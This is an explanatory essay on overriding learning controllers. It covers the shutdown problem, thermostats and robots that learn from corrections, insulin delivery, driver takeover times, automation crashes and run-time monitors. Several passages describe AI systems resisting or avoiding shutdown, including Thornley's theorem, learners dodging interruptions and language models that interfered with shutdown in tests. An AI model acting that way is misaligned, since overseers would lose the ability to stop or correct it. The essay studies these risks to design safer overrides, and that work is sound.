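A safely interruptible learner doesn't try to prevent an override, but it doesn't help with one either. MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley where Armstrong was an associate, described interruptibility as one part of corrigibility. A corrigible system recognises that it may be flawed and assists the people who correct it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists what an influential 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues requires beyond tolerating shutdown: the system must not deceive its programmers, should tend to repair broken safety measures, and should preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. Indifference provides none of this, and an indifferent robot would step on the button that disables the interruption if that button lay on the direct path in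 the gridworld. Orseau and Armstrong point out that a robot with a scheduled shutdown at two every morning should prepare for it, which may require a completely different method.

For a warehouse robot, indifference may still be enough, because people can maintain the button themselves. Asking for more than indifference also has risks, so corrections meant to teach need more careful design. A learner that earns reward for cooperating with overrides could start to provoke them. If each stop counts as a penalty, the learner can avoid stops without doing its job, like the simulated lander in Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa's *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) that never lands.

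Another objection is that the proofs cover only simple learners. Most assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action, while in a neural network, correcting one estimate also shifts others. Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether every algorithm could be made safely interruptible, for example those that search directly for a good policy. The experiments are somewhat reassuring. Rainbow, a neural network, behaved as the theory predicts, and Conrad and colleagues' drones used a policy-search method. But the evidence comes from only two simulated tasks, and neither method comes with a guarantee.

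The most serious objection concerns learners that can plan. Q-learning ignores the person because of how it processes past overrides. A system with a good model of the world, including its own off switch, could foresee an interruption it has never experienced, and no correction to its log would prevent that. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that ignoring how the overrides work is generally suboptimal in a modified-action problem. Thorstad also sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which makes six assumptions about an agent's preferences and planning. Under these assumptions, the agent will prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen with the press.

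Orseau and Armstrong's ideal agent is a partial answer, because it plans extremely well and still doesn't learn to resist interruption. However, it plans as if nobody will interrupt it again, and a system that learned to plan by itself might not make that assumption. Langlois and Everitt reply that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a reward maximiser. Many algorithms have built-in assumptions, and designers can choose algorithms that keep a learner from taking overrides into account. This is a good reason to prefer those algorithms, but it helps less with a system that forms its own model of the people around it.

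Thorstad questions the premises instead. Staying switched on helps with many goals, but a system may have several goals at once, and respect for what people want could outweigh the rest. Thorstad's example is a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. Thornley's theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, so it doesn't cover an agent that does care. These replies show that a capable planner need not resist an override, but a particular planner still might, and training can produce resistance that nobody intended. Thorstad reviews the evidence and confirms that some trained and frozen language models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the tendency can be present before deployment. This is a strong argument for barriers outside the learner, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*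 advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms that operate outside an agent's reasoning loop.

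## Controllers that treat an override as a lesson

Safely interruptible learners are designed to learn nothing from an override. Many products instead use overrides as training data, because a person who steps in often has information that the controller lacks.

To learn from an override, a controller records the situation, its own command, the person's command and usually what happened next. It can copy the person's command in similar situations, or count the override as a penalty and avoid whatever led to it. It can also treat the person's command as another trial and evaluate it by its results. The controller's behaviour may change within minutes, the next day or in a software release months later.

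### Thermostats and lights

The Nest Learning Thermostat, on sale since 2011, builds a weekly schedule mostly by copying the temperatures people choose. According to Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*, the first three generations add every change to the schedule for about the first week, then act only on two or more similar changes. A change repeated on Monday and Tuesday applies to every weekday, one repeated on two consecutive Mondays applies only to Mondays, and one repeated on Friday and Saturday applies to all seven days. The thermostat leaves alone any entry the owner has typed into the schedule, according to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*.

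A thermostat that copies people's choices ignores what the energy costs, so some controllers use penalties instead. BrainBox AI's *Comfort speaks in more than one way* describes a building controller that makes small changes and waits for a reaction. It "wins" if it saves energy and nobody responds, and "loses" if someone overrides it. Suppose the controller earns 1 point for each day at a lower temperature and has 5 points deducted for an override. It will keep the lower temperature as long as that leads to an override on fewer than one day in five. The same approach can work for lighting, where people override the controller with the wall switch. In *LightLearn*, Park, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) used their own offices to test a reinforcement learner that adapts to the occupant.

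A controller penalized only for overrides treats the absence of an override as a sign of comfort, which can be wrong. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed a woman who had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of adjusting it. A controller that learned only from overrides would have classed her as comfortable, although the house was too cold for her.

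Measured rates of thermostat overrides depend on what researchers count. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 1,385 Californian households. Those given a programmable smart thermostat that didn't learn overrode it nearly 1.7 times a day. The overrides typically used more energy than the schedule would have, and the thermostats produced no significant saving. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports overrides on about 5% of summer days in 2,133 Ontario homes, but it counts only those between 11 am and 5 pm, and only if no earlier override was still in force at 10 am.

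In the Ontario homes, overrides were more than twice as common on days above 80°F as on days that stayed below 70°F. People also respond faster to bigger setpoint changes. In *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, a Northeastern University dissertation, people living alone took a median of 15 minutes to respond to an 8°F change and 30 minutes to respond to a 2°F change. Overrides therefore depend on the weather and the controller's latest action as well as the person's preferences. A learning controller that records only the time and the chosen temperature will treat an override made because of a hot afternoon as a new preference.

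Yang and Newman's study also shows how hard it is for owners to predict what the thermostat will learn from their overrides. They interviewed 23 people in 19 households in 2012, most of them comfortable with technology. Nine said the Nest had learned their settings well enough, and eight said it hadn't. One man had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting, and the thermostat added the change to its schedule. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. Another deleted the odd entries from his schedule, found that the thermostat had stopped learning and assumed it was his fault. He had typed in all the remaining entries himself, and Google's rule about leaving such entries alone may explain why the learning stopped.

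### Robots that learn from corrections

Engineers who train robot arms override them as a way of teaching. A common method is human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning (HIL-SERL). A person first guides the arm through the task several times, and the system stores these demonstrations. The robot then tries the task while the person watches with a hand on a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers the arm. When the person moves the knob, their command replaces the robot's, and the system logs the command the arm carried out.

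The system records everything the arm does in one data store and copies the person's corrections into a second, which also holds the demonstrations. A separate program draws equal amounts of data from each store to update the robot's value estimates and policy, with a reward for completing the task. The corrections therefore get far more weight than their number would give them. The robot receives the updated policy while it is still practising, so a correction can change its behaviour within minutes.

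HIL-SERL's updates are off-policy, like Q-learning's, so the robot can learn from a correction without assuming it was right. This matters because many corrections aren't right. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A robot that copied them would have learned nothing useful, or something worse, from at least three corrections in ten.

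The timing of a correction also affects what the robot learns. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that the operator complete the task for the robot in the first three to five attempts, then leave it to explore until time runs out. After five failures in a row, the operator should demonstrate the whole task again. Within safe limits, letting the robot struggle often worked better than frequent help. The procedure is hard to follow strictly, and teaching can conflict with supervising because the best moment to step in for safety may be too early for the robot's learning.

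Several systems from 2026 leave routine corrections to software. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports that, on five tasks with a real arm, human interventions fell by 57% and average success rose by 8.6% compared with HIL-SERL. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), reached an average success rate of 89.67% on five real tasks after 29 to 131 minutes of training on each. The robot took about ten steps a second, so a three-second correction supplied about 30 examples. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced human corrections with automatic ones. On five of six tasks, its robot reached 100% success at least as quickly as one trained with HIL-SERL, and needed fewer corrections as training went on.

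People still had to handle some of the failures. In one example from *UniIntervene++*, the robot moved as if it were carrying an object it wasn't holding, and the attempt would have failed if nobody had taken over.

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, and too much can be as dangerous as too little. An automated system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose from a pump. Tandem's Control-IQ works from settings that the user and a clinician enter, including a background rate of insulin and the amount needed per gram of carbohydrate. It adjusts the dose all day but doesn't change those settings. The user can give an extra dose, change a setting or switch the automation off. The system accounts for the extra insulin still in the body, but the same readings will lead to the same dose next month.

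The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, adapts its doses. *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes* explains that the device needs only the user's body weight to start. Instead of counting carbohydrates, the user reports whether a meal is usual, more than usual or less than usual. The iLet sets the background rate itself from recent glucose readings and insulin needs. The user can choose a glucose target of 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL, but *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* notes that the algorithm takes over the other decisions that pump users traditionally make.

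With so few controls, a user who wants more insulin may be tempted to report a meal they aren't going to eat. This could cause dangerously low glucose, and it would also mislead an adaptive system. If glucose falls sharply after a "usual lunch" that never happened, the system may give less insulin for the next real lunch. The user's glucose would then run high, giving them a reason to report another false meal.

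Trials measure how much of the day glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. In a 13-week randomised trial, the iLet increased this time by 11 percentage points compared with usual care, which for some people already included another automated system. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, fell by 0.5 points more with the iLet, and time with low glucose didn't differ. Control-IQ also increased time in range by 11 points in a six-month trial published in 2019, but compared with a pump and sensor without automation. Another adaptive system, the Medtronic 780G, adds learning to a PID controller. *Closed-loop therapy* reports that more than 100,000 780G users spent an average of 72% of the day in range, but it has no comparison group.

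These results don't show that adapting the doses gives better control than good fixed settings, because the comparison groups were too different. The iLet's clearer advantage is that users don't have to work out the settings or count carbohydrates, but they lose most of the ways to correct a dose they disagree with.

### Takeovers as training data for cars

"Every time the customers drive the car, they're training the systems to be better," Elon Musk said of Tesla's cars, according to Axios' *What Tesla knows about you* (2019). Tesla's documents describe the company learning from this driving, rather than each car learning from its own driver. The Model S owner's manual explains that the car may send usage and diagnostic data to Tesla, which analyses it to improve its products. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* states that owners have to opt in to "fleet learning", and that the car collects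 video clips for it only in limited scenarios.

Some takeovers end up in the training data. Jacobs's *Former Tesla employees say full self-driving is nowhere near as capable* summarises Reuters interviews with former employees who labelled clips for Tesla's neural networks, including some of drivers' last-second interventions. Tesla can also learn from drivers who haven't turned the automation on. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, it describes a "shadow mode" in which the software runs without controlling the car, so that Tesla can compare the software's choices with the driver's.

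In all these accounts, the learning happens at Tesla, and the car's controller doesn't change between releases. A takeover has no immediate effect on how the car drives, but it may help change a later release for every driver.

### Working out what an override meant

An override can mean "never do this", "not today" or "I pressed the wrong button", but the controller receives the same signal each time. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a home heating trial in which occupants complained of discomfort three times in 30 days. In two cases, the room was at 18°C, the temperature they had said they preferred at that time. A learning controller would have to guess whether their preference had changed or someone was just cold that day.

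Tesla's attempt in 2026 shows how asking people why they overrode a controller can fail. After a takeover, the car displayed a menu of reasons for the driver to choose from, such as "Preference", "Comfort" or "Critical". Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes its writer taking over to back into a parking space, which the software couldn't yet do on request. He usually chose "Preference", which registered a complaint although nothing had gone wrong. The menu stayed on the screen until the driver answered, which annoyed many owners so much that they pressed "Critical" every time, according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026). Tesla dropped the menu that November.

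A controller can also wait for the override to happen again. Suppose one change in five reflects a lasting preference, which always leads to the same change the next day. The rest are exceptions, which recur the next day one time in ten. After one change, the chance that it is lasting is 20%. After two days running, it is:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71%

After three days it is 96%. This supports the Nest's rule of waiting for a second change, although an owner whose preference really has changed must make an extra override. The rule fails when exceptions come in a row, such as when someone has a visitor.

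Suppose a house is normally at 20°C in the evening, and a guest who prefers 17°C stays on Monday and Tuesday. The learning thermostat follows the Nest's rule for weekdays:

| Day | Temperature wanted | Fixed schedule | Learning thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 17°C | 20°C, override | 20°C, override |
| Tuesday | 17°C | 20°C, override | 20°C, override |
| Wednesday | 20°C | 20°C | 17°C, override |
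| Thursday | 20°C | 20°C | 17°C, override |
| Friday | 20°C | 20°C | 20°C |

The wrong guess raises the number of overrides from two to four. The thermostat recovers by Friday only because the owner makes the same correction twice. If the owner puts on a jumper on Thursday instead, the schedule stays at 17°C.

### Overriding without teaching

The main argument for learning from overrides is that people shouldn't have to make the same correction every day. At 1.7 overrides a day, a household makes more than 600 a year. Many people never set up a schedule that would prevent this. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, a nine-year study of 1,263 Californian homes by Méndez, Meier and colleagues, found that 63% kept the factory schedules, with little difference in temperature between them. A learning thermostat can build a better schedule from the changes these people already make.

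The evidence that this works is better for robots than for homes. In the home heating trial, the learning controller quickly gave comfort more weight after a cold second day, but comfort was still worse overall than with a constant setpoint. A standard formula predicted that 14% of people would be dissatisfied with the learning controller's temperatures, compared with 7.3% for the constant setpoint. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* attributes this partly to the controller's changing behaviour in the first days, and suggests a longer trial might have gone better.

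The argument against these controllers is that nobody can override them without also changing what they do later. Some of Yang and Newman's participants started to ration their overrides. One erased a chaotic schedule and then limited himself to about three changes a day. Another set his schedule by hand so that the thermostat wouldn't learn from his family. In a house this is a nuisance, but a driver or a nurse who hesitates because an override might have lasting effects could cause an accident.

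Designers can let people override a controller without teaching it. Yang and Newman proposed "exception flagging", in which the controller learns from every change except those the person marks as unusual. They recognised that people may not know at the time whether a change is an exception, and that it's unclear when to ask them later. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes a "Suggestions" mode on the newest Nest, in which the owner accepts or rejects each suggested change to the schedule. The owner can also erase what the thermostat has learned.

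Google's *Hold the temperature on your thermostat* recommends a temporary hold for visitors, which can last up to 24 hours. This looks like the simplest solution, but the first three generations of the learning model don't have the feature, and the instructions don't specify whether the newest model learns from a hold. An owner who wants to be sure it doesn't can turn learning off first, which keeps the existing schedule.

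For a machine that can hurt someone, the safer default is to learn from an override only if a person marks it as a lesson. A robot arm can have an emergency stop that is separate from the knob used for teaching, so nobody has to think about training data before pressing the stop. But if the robot learns nothing from the stop, it may repeat the dangerous movement and someone will have to stop it again. Engineers can avoid this by recording the stop and reviewing it before they train the next version. The override then works the same way every time, but the machine takes longer to improve.

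## Whether the person can step in in time

An emergency stop that works perfectly can still fail if someone presses it too late. Engineers can check for this by treating the person as a part of the control loop that adds delay, as a slow valve does. A driver who takes over from an automated car has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide whether to brake or steer, and move their hands and feet back to the controls. The car then needs time to slow down or change course.

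### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies in which drivers took over from a car that had been steering and controlling its own speed. Take-over time was measured from an alert or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times from these studies had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Individual drivers vary more than these averages do.

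At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres every second, so it travels 76 metres in 2.72 seconds. Firm braking on a dry road, at about 7 m/s², takes another 55 metres, for a total of 131 metres. If the driver takes one standard deviation longer, the car travels 116 metres before it begins to slow.

In studies that compared drivers with and without a phone or tablet in hand, those holding one took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Zhang and colleagues found in separate work that moving the arms back to the controls takes longer than perceiving and processing the alert, which may explain why holding a device delays drivers so much. Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over. In a handful of studies, they responded about 1.4 seconds faster to alerts with a sound or vibration than to purely visual ones. Age had no consistent effect on response time.

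Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. Its baseline is an urgent situation in which the driver is looking at a mounted screen, hears an alert and has no other traffic to consider, in a car that doesn't need constant supervision. Each of the other rows changes one thing:

| Situation | Predicted average | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s | 60 m |
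| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 s | 75 m |
| The alert makes no sound | 2.66 s | 74 m |
| There is other traffic to consider | 2.58 s | 72 m |
| The situation isn't urgent | 3.43 s | 95 m |
| The driver is supposed to be supervising | 1.62 s | 45 m |

A longer takeover time isn't always worse. Drivers who have time to spare use it to check their mirrors and settle into their seats, while some of the fastest responses in the studies were violent swerves or hard braking. When nothing is urgent, takeover times vary widely. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, the slowest driver would have travelled more than 700 metres in that time.

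The averages probably make takeovers look easier than they are. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars, and people in a simulator usually know that something is going to happen. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, such as one who has fallen asleep, so Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe amount of warning. Most of the measured times start at an alert, so they don't include the time a driver needs to notice a fault that sets off no alert.

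Drivers of real cars can take over quickly, but the alert sometimes comes very late. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with an overall average of 1.14 seconds. Many of these drivers were probably testing the cars and expecting trouble. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations their lane-keeping couldn't handle. The alerts came 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the cars left their lanes, which is less time than the fastest average in any of Zhang and colleagues' studies.

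### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are badly placed to rescue the systems they supervise. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't automate. This usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails, both of which are harder than they sound.

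Watching is hard because people can't keep their attention for long on something that hardly ever changes. Bainbridge cites wartime research on vigilance that found the limit to be about half an hour. Taking over is hard because manual skill fades without practice. The person also needs more skill than usual, since the controller has probably failed in unusual conditions, and they need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A driver who looks up at an alert has only a few seconds to understand the situation.

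The last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice. Suppose someone drives 15,000 km a year. If the car needs help every 100 km, the driver intervenes 150 times a year; if it needs help every 10,000 km, the driver intervenes once or twice. Even if lack of practice raised the chance of botching each takeover from 1% to 10%, the expected number of botched takeovers would still fall from 1.5 a year to 0.15. Lack of practice is therefore a reason to expect less from the override as a system improves, but a poor argument against improving the system.

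Later research suggests that some skills fade much faster than others. In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. This loss is more worrying for an override, because a pilot has to recognise a failure before hand-flying can help.

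Doctors may lose skill in a similar way. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced software to help find growths during colonoscopies. When experienced doctors worked without the software, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

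Evidence on attention is stronger. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reviews much of it. In one experiment, people could recognise hazards in less than half a second when half of the short road scenes contained them. When only 1% of scenes contained hazards, people missed 57% of them after a brief look, even though the hazards were obvious. A driver supervising a good system is in the second situation. Studies on real roads also find that drivers spend more time on phones and screens, and look away for longer, when the car is steering.

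### What US investigators have found

The NTSB investigated two 2024 crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on certain highways. The driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. One night in San Antonio, a Ford travelling at 75 mph (120 km/h) hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in view for about 12 seconds, more than four times the average takeover time. Neither the Ford's driver nor its automation braked or steered away.

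The driver had been looking at the central screen for directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. A camera was monitoring his eyes, but the system gave an alert only after he had looked away for five seconds without a break, and each brief glance at the road restarted the count. In the last 30 seconds he had received two alerts and looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds. Euro NCAP, which rates car safety in Europe, expects a monitor to add up short glances and to restart its count only after the driver has watched the road for two seconds.

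In Philadelphia, a Ford doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit and killed two people beside a broken-down car. The NTSB blamed the driver's alcohol use, overreliance on the automation and probable phone use. She appeared to be holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated this position, the driver-monitoring camera system classified a driver looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. Speeding also reduced the time the stopped cars would have been visible, from 7.9 seconds at the speed limit to about 5 seconds at 71 mph.

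In both crashes, the override would have worked if the drivers had used it. Automation isn't solely to blame, since drunk and distracted people also crash ordinary cars. But in every crash the NTSB has investigated involving this kind of driver assistance, it has found that drivers were inattentive because they relied too much on the system. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the systems "convenience features rather than safety enhancements" at a hearing reported in WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*.

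Sometimes a driver has no chance to respond. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving handles glare, fog and dust. Despite its name, the system needs constant supervision, and it should warn the driver when its cameras can't see. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA reviewed nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian, and found that the system warned the driver immediately before the crash or not at all. Tesla later improved the detection software, but the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents. By December 2025, NHTSA was also examining 62 complaints about running red lights and other traffic violations. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reports that many drivers in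 accidents said the car had behaved erratically without warning.

A person can also override the system in time and make things worse. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports a July 2026 finding that a Tesla driver in Texas overrode the driver assistance by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The system had given the driver full authority, as most override designs aim to do.

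Public records rarely show which step of a takeover failed. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths involving Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deaths with similarly redacted records.

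Crash counts are also inconclusive, because they partly measure how well each company finds out about its own crashes. Tesla submitted 2,439 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers, but its cars send crash data automatically. Ford learned of one of its two fatal crashes from a message board and of the other from the NTSB.

Some vehicles now leave out the driver's controls. Tesla's Cybercab, which began carrying paying passengers in Austin in September 2026, has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. The day this service began, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the vehicle meets safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Because passengers can't take the wheel, safety depends entirely on the automation and any other means of stopping the vehicle.

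### When the machine's behaviour changes

People who supervise a machine learn how it normally behaves, and they often step in because it hasn't behaved that way. If its normal behaviour changes, they may step in too late or when they don't need to.

Suppose a car is approaching a red light at 50 km/h. A supervising driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes firmly will stop in about 35 metres. If the car has always started braking 60 metres from the line, the driver can tell at 59 metres that something is wrong, with almost two seconds to spare. Suppose the car then learns to brake at 40 metres, because this saves time and is still safe. A driver who relies on the old pattern will take over at nearly every light. Once drivers get used to the new pattern, they will not suspect a fault until 40 metres, which leaves about 0.4 seconds to spare. These figures are invented, but they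 show how a harmless improvement in the controller can use up most of the person's margin.

Experiments with AI advisers support the idea that changes to a system can catch people off guard. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when developers update a system whose advice people can accept or overrule. It calls an update compatible if the system stays correct in the cases where users have learned to trust it.

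For example, an adviser might be right on 80 of 100 images and wrong on the other 20, which are all blurred. Its user learns to overrule it on blurred images and gets 18 of those right, so together they score 98. A new version is right on 90 images, including all the blurred ones, but makes ten new mistakes on clear ones. The user still overrules it on the blurred images, getting 18 right, and accepts its advice on the 80 clear ones, of which 70 are right. Their combined score falls to 88, even though the adviser alone has improved from 80 to 90.

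Bansal and colleagues tested this with people in a companion study the same year. Participants made repeated decisions with a simulated adviser, learned where it tended to go wrong, and received an updated adviser partway through. A more accurate update could lower the team's performance if it made mistakes where participants had not learned to expect them. Bansal and colleagues also found the problem outside artificial tasks, as standard training methods failed to produce compatible updates in three high-stakes domains. They propose penalising new mistakes more heavily during retraining, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

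Keeping a system's updates compatible with what a user has experienced can reduce its accuracy, by an amount that depends partly on the user. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to tailor this compatibility to each user. In one test on six groups of records standing in for users, choosing the best method for each group improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by an average of 12.7%. The gain ranged from about 4% to more than 60%, so the average is a poor guide for any one user.

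A change to a language model can matter to some users and not to others. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The share of its answers to programming problems that would run without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the later version put extra formatting marks around the code. A person reading the code would hardly notice the marks, but software that ran the output directly would stop working.

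GPT-4's weights were fixed between releases, as a Tesla's driving software is between updates. A periodic update can surprise a user as much as continuous learning can, and perhaps more abruptly, because months of changes arrive at once. But an update has a date and a version number. The manufacturer can test it and tell users what has changed, and a driver who discovers a new fault can warn others with the same version. A controller that learns continuously in each house or car has none of these advantages by default. Its changes may be too small to notice from day to day, and one owner's experience may not apply to another's machine. It may still be easier to supervise if it learns to behave as its owner expects.

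Estimates of how much continuous learning slows people down are mostly guesswork. The evidence on takeover times, attention and fading skill comes overwhelmingly from automation that followed fixed rules or did not change between releases. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study gave or withheld approval on a screen and did not have to prevent a crash. NASA's F/A-18 tests are more relevant because the gain changed while pilots were steering and they usually had to work harder, but only two pilots took part. The X-15 accident shows how much a pilot may have to work out at once, but a single flight can't establish a typical response time.

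A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Drivers could practise in a simulated car over several days, with the braking gradually changing for half of them, and then all face the same sudden fault. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the one-second gain from an earlier takeover remains when the car no longer behaves as it did during practice.

### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people could lose effective control of a machine by reacting too slowly, even if they could in principle stop it. A driver, for example, may see a wall but be unable to stop before hitting it. Wiener argued that people could also be too slow to understand a learning machine. They might eventually work out why it had chosen a strategy, but only long after the strategy had taken effect, when their criticism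 would no longer matter. He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

One of Wiener's examples was a program that had learned to play draughts well enough to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel replied in the same journal that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel didn't change his mind, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) he still wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

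Samuel's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks learning gives a machine a will of its own, but it doesn't deal with the delay. A machine can follow its programmer's rules exactly and produce a move the programmer didn't foresee, as Samuel's own program did whenever it beat him. The danger doesn't require learning, either. The computers on Qantas flight 72 followed fixed rules, and they pitched the aircraft down before the captain could intervene.

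Wiener's two delays need different remedies. If a machine acts faster than a person can respond, it has to run more slowly or another device has to stop it. If it changes faster than people can understand it, a fast way to stop it isn't enough, because nobody will know when to use it. The designer also has to limit how far the machine can change before someone examines the result.

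## Keeping an override effective while a system learns

An override has to keep working after the machine has changed in ways nobody tested. Engineers protect it by preventing the learner from affecting it and by restricting when the learner may change. They add an automatic monitor for failures that happen too fast for a person to respond.

### Putting the override outside the learner

Engineers can protect the selector between automatic and manual control by placing it between the learner and the actuator and ensuring that none of the learner's outputs can move it. The learner should be able to read the selector's position, so that it doesn't treat a person's command as its own output, but it doesn't need to change that position. The learner can't alter a hard-wired stop either, however its weights change.

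Separate wiring doesn't stop a learner from avoiding the people who use the override. The delivery robot switched to the long route without tampering with anything. An external stop therefore still needs a suitable learning rule.

Designers also have to decide who can end an override. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that ran the cooling plant at two sites with control systems from the company Trane. Fixed rules ran each plant by default, and the learner took over only when an operator flipped a switch. Either Trane or the learner's developers could turn it off, but only Trane could turn it back on. No timer could cancel the override, whereas a thermostat's schedule does.

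### Monitors and fallback controllers

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time monitors, which watch a controller and step in when it is about to break a safety limit. The controller here was a person, but it could also be a neural network.

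A common design, the Simplex architecture, has a complex controller that normally runs the plant, a simple fallback controller that engineers can check thoroughly, and a decision module that switches between them. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one switching rule. At every step, the module predicts what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the fallback then took over. If the plant could break a safety limit in that case, the module switches to the fallback immediately.

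The module has to look ahead because a plant can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can't stop in time.

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car towards a wall at a speed v of 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The fallback brakes at b = 5 m/s². The monitor checks the car every half second (T = 0.5), and between checks the learner could accelerate at up to a = 2 m/s². To leave the learner in control until the next check, the monitor needs this much room:

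distance = v·T + ½·a·T² + (v + a·T)² / 2b

The first two terms add up to the distance the car could cover before the next check, about 10 metres. The last term is the braking distance from the higher speed, about 44 metres. The monitor must therefore switch if the car is less than 54 metres from the wall.

The braking distance from 20 metres per second is only 40 metres, so a simpler monitor might wait to intervene until the car was that close. If it found the car 41 metres away, it would leave the learner in control. Half a second later, the car could be 31 metres from the wall at 21 metres per second. The fallback would then brake as hard as it could, but the car would still hit the wall at about 42 km/h.

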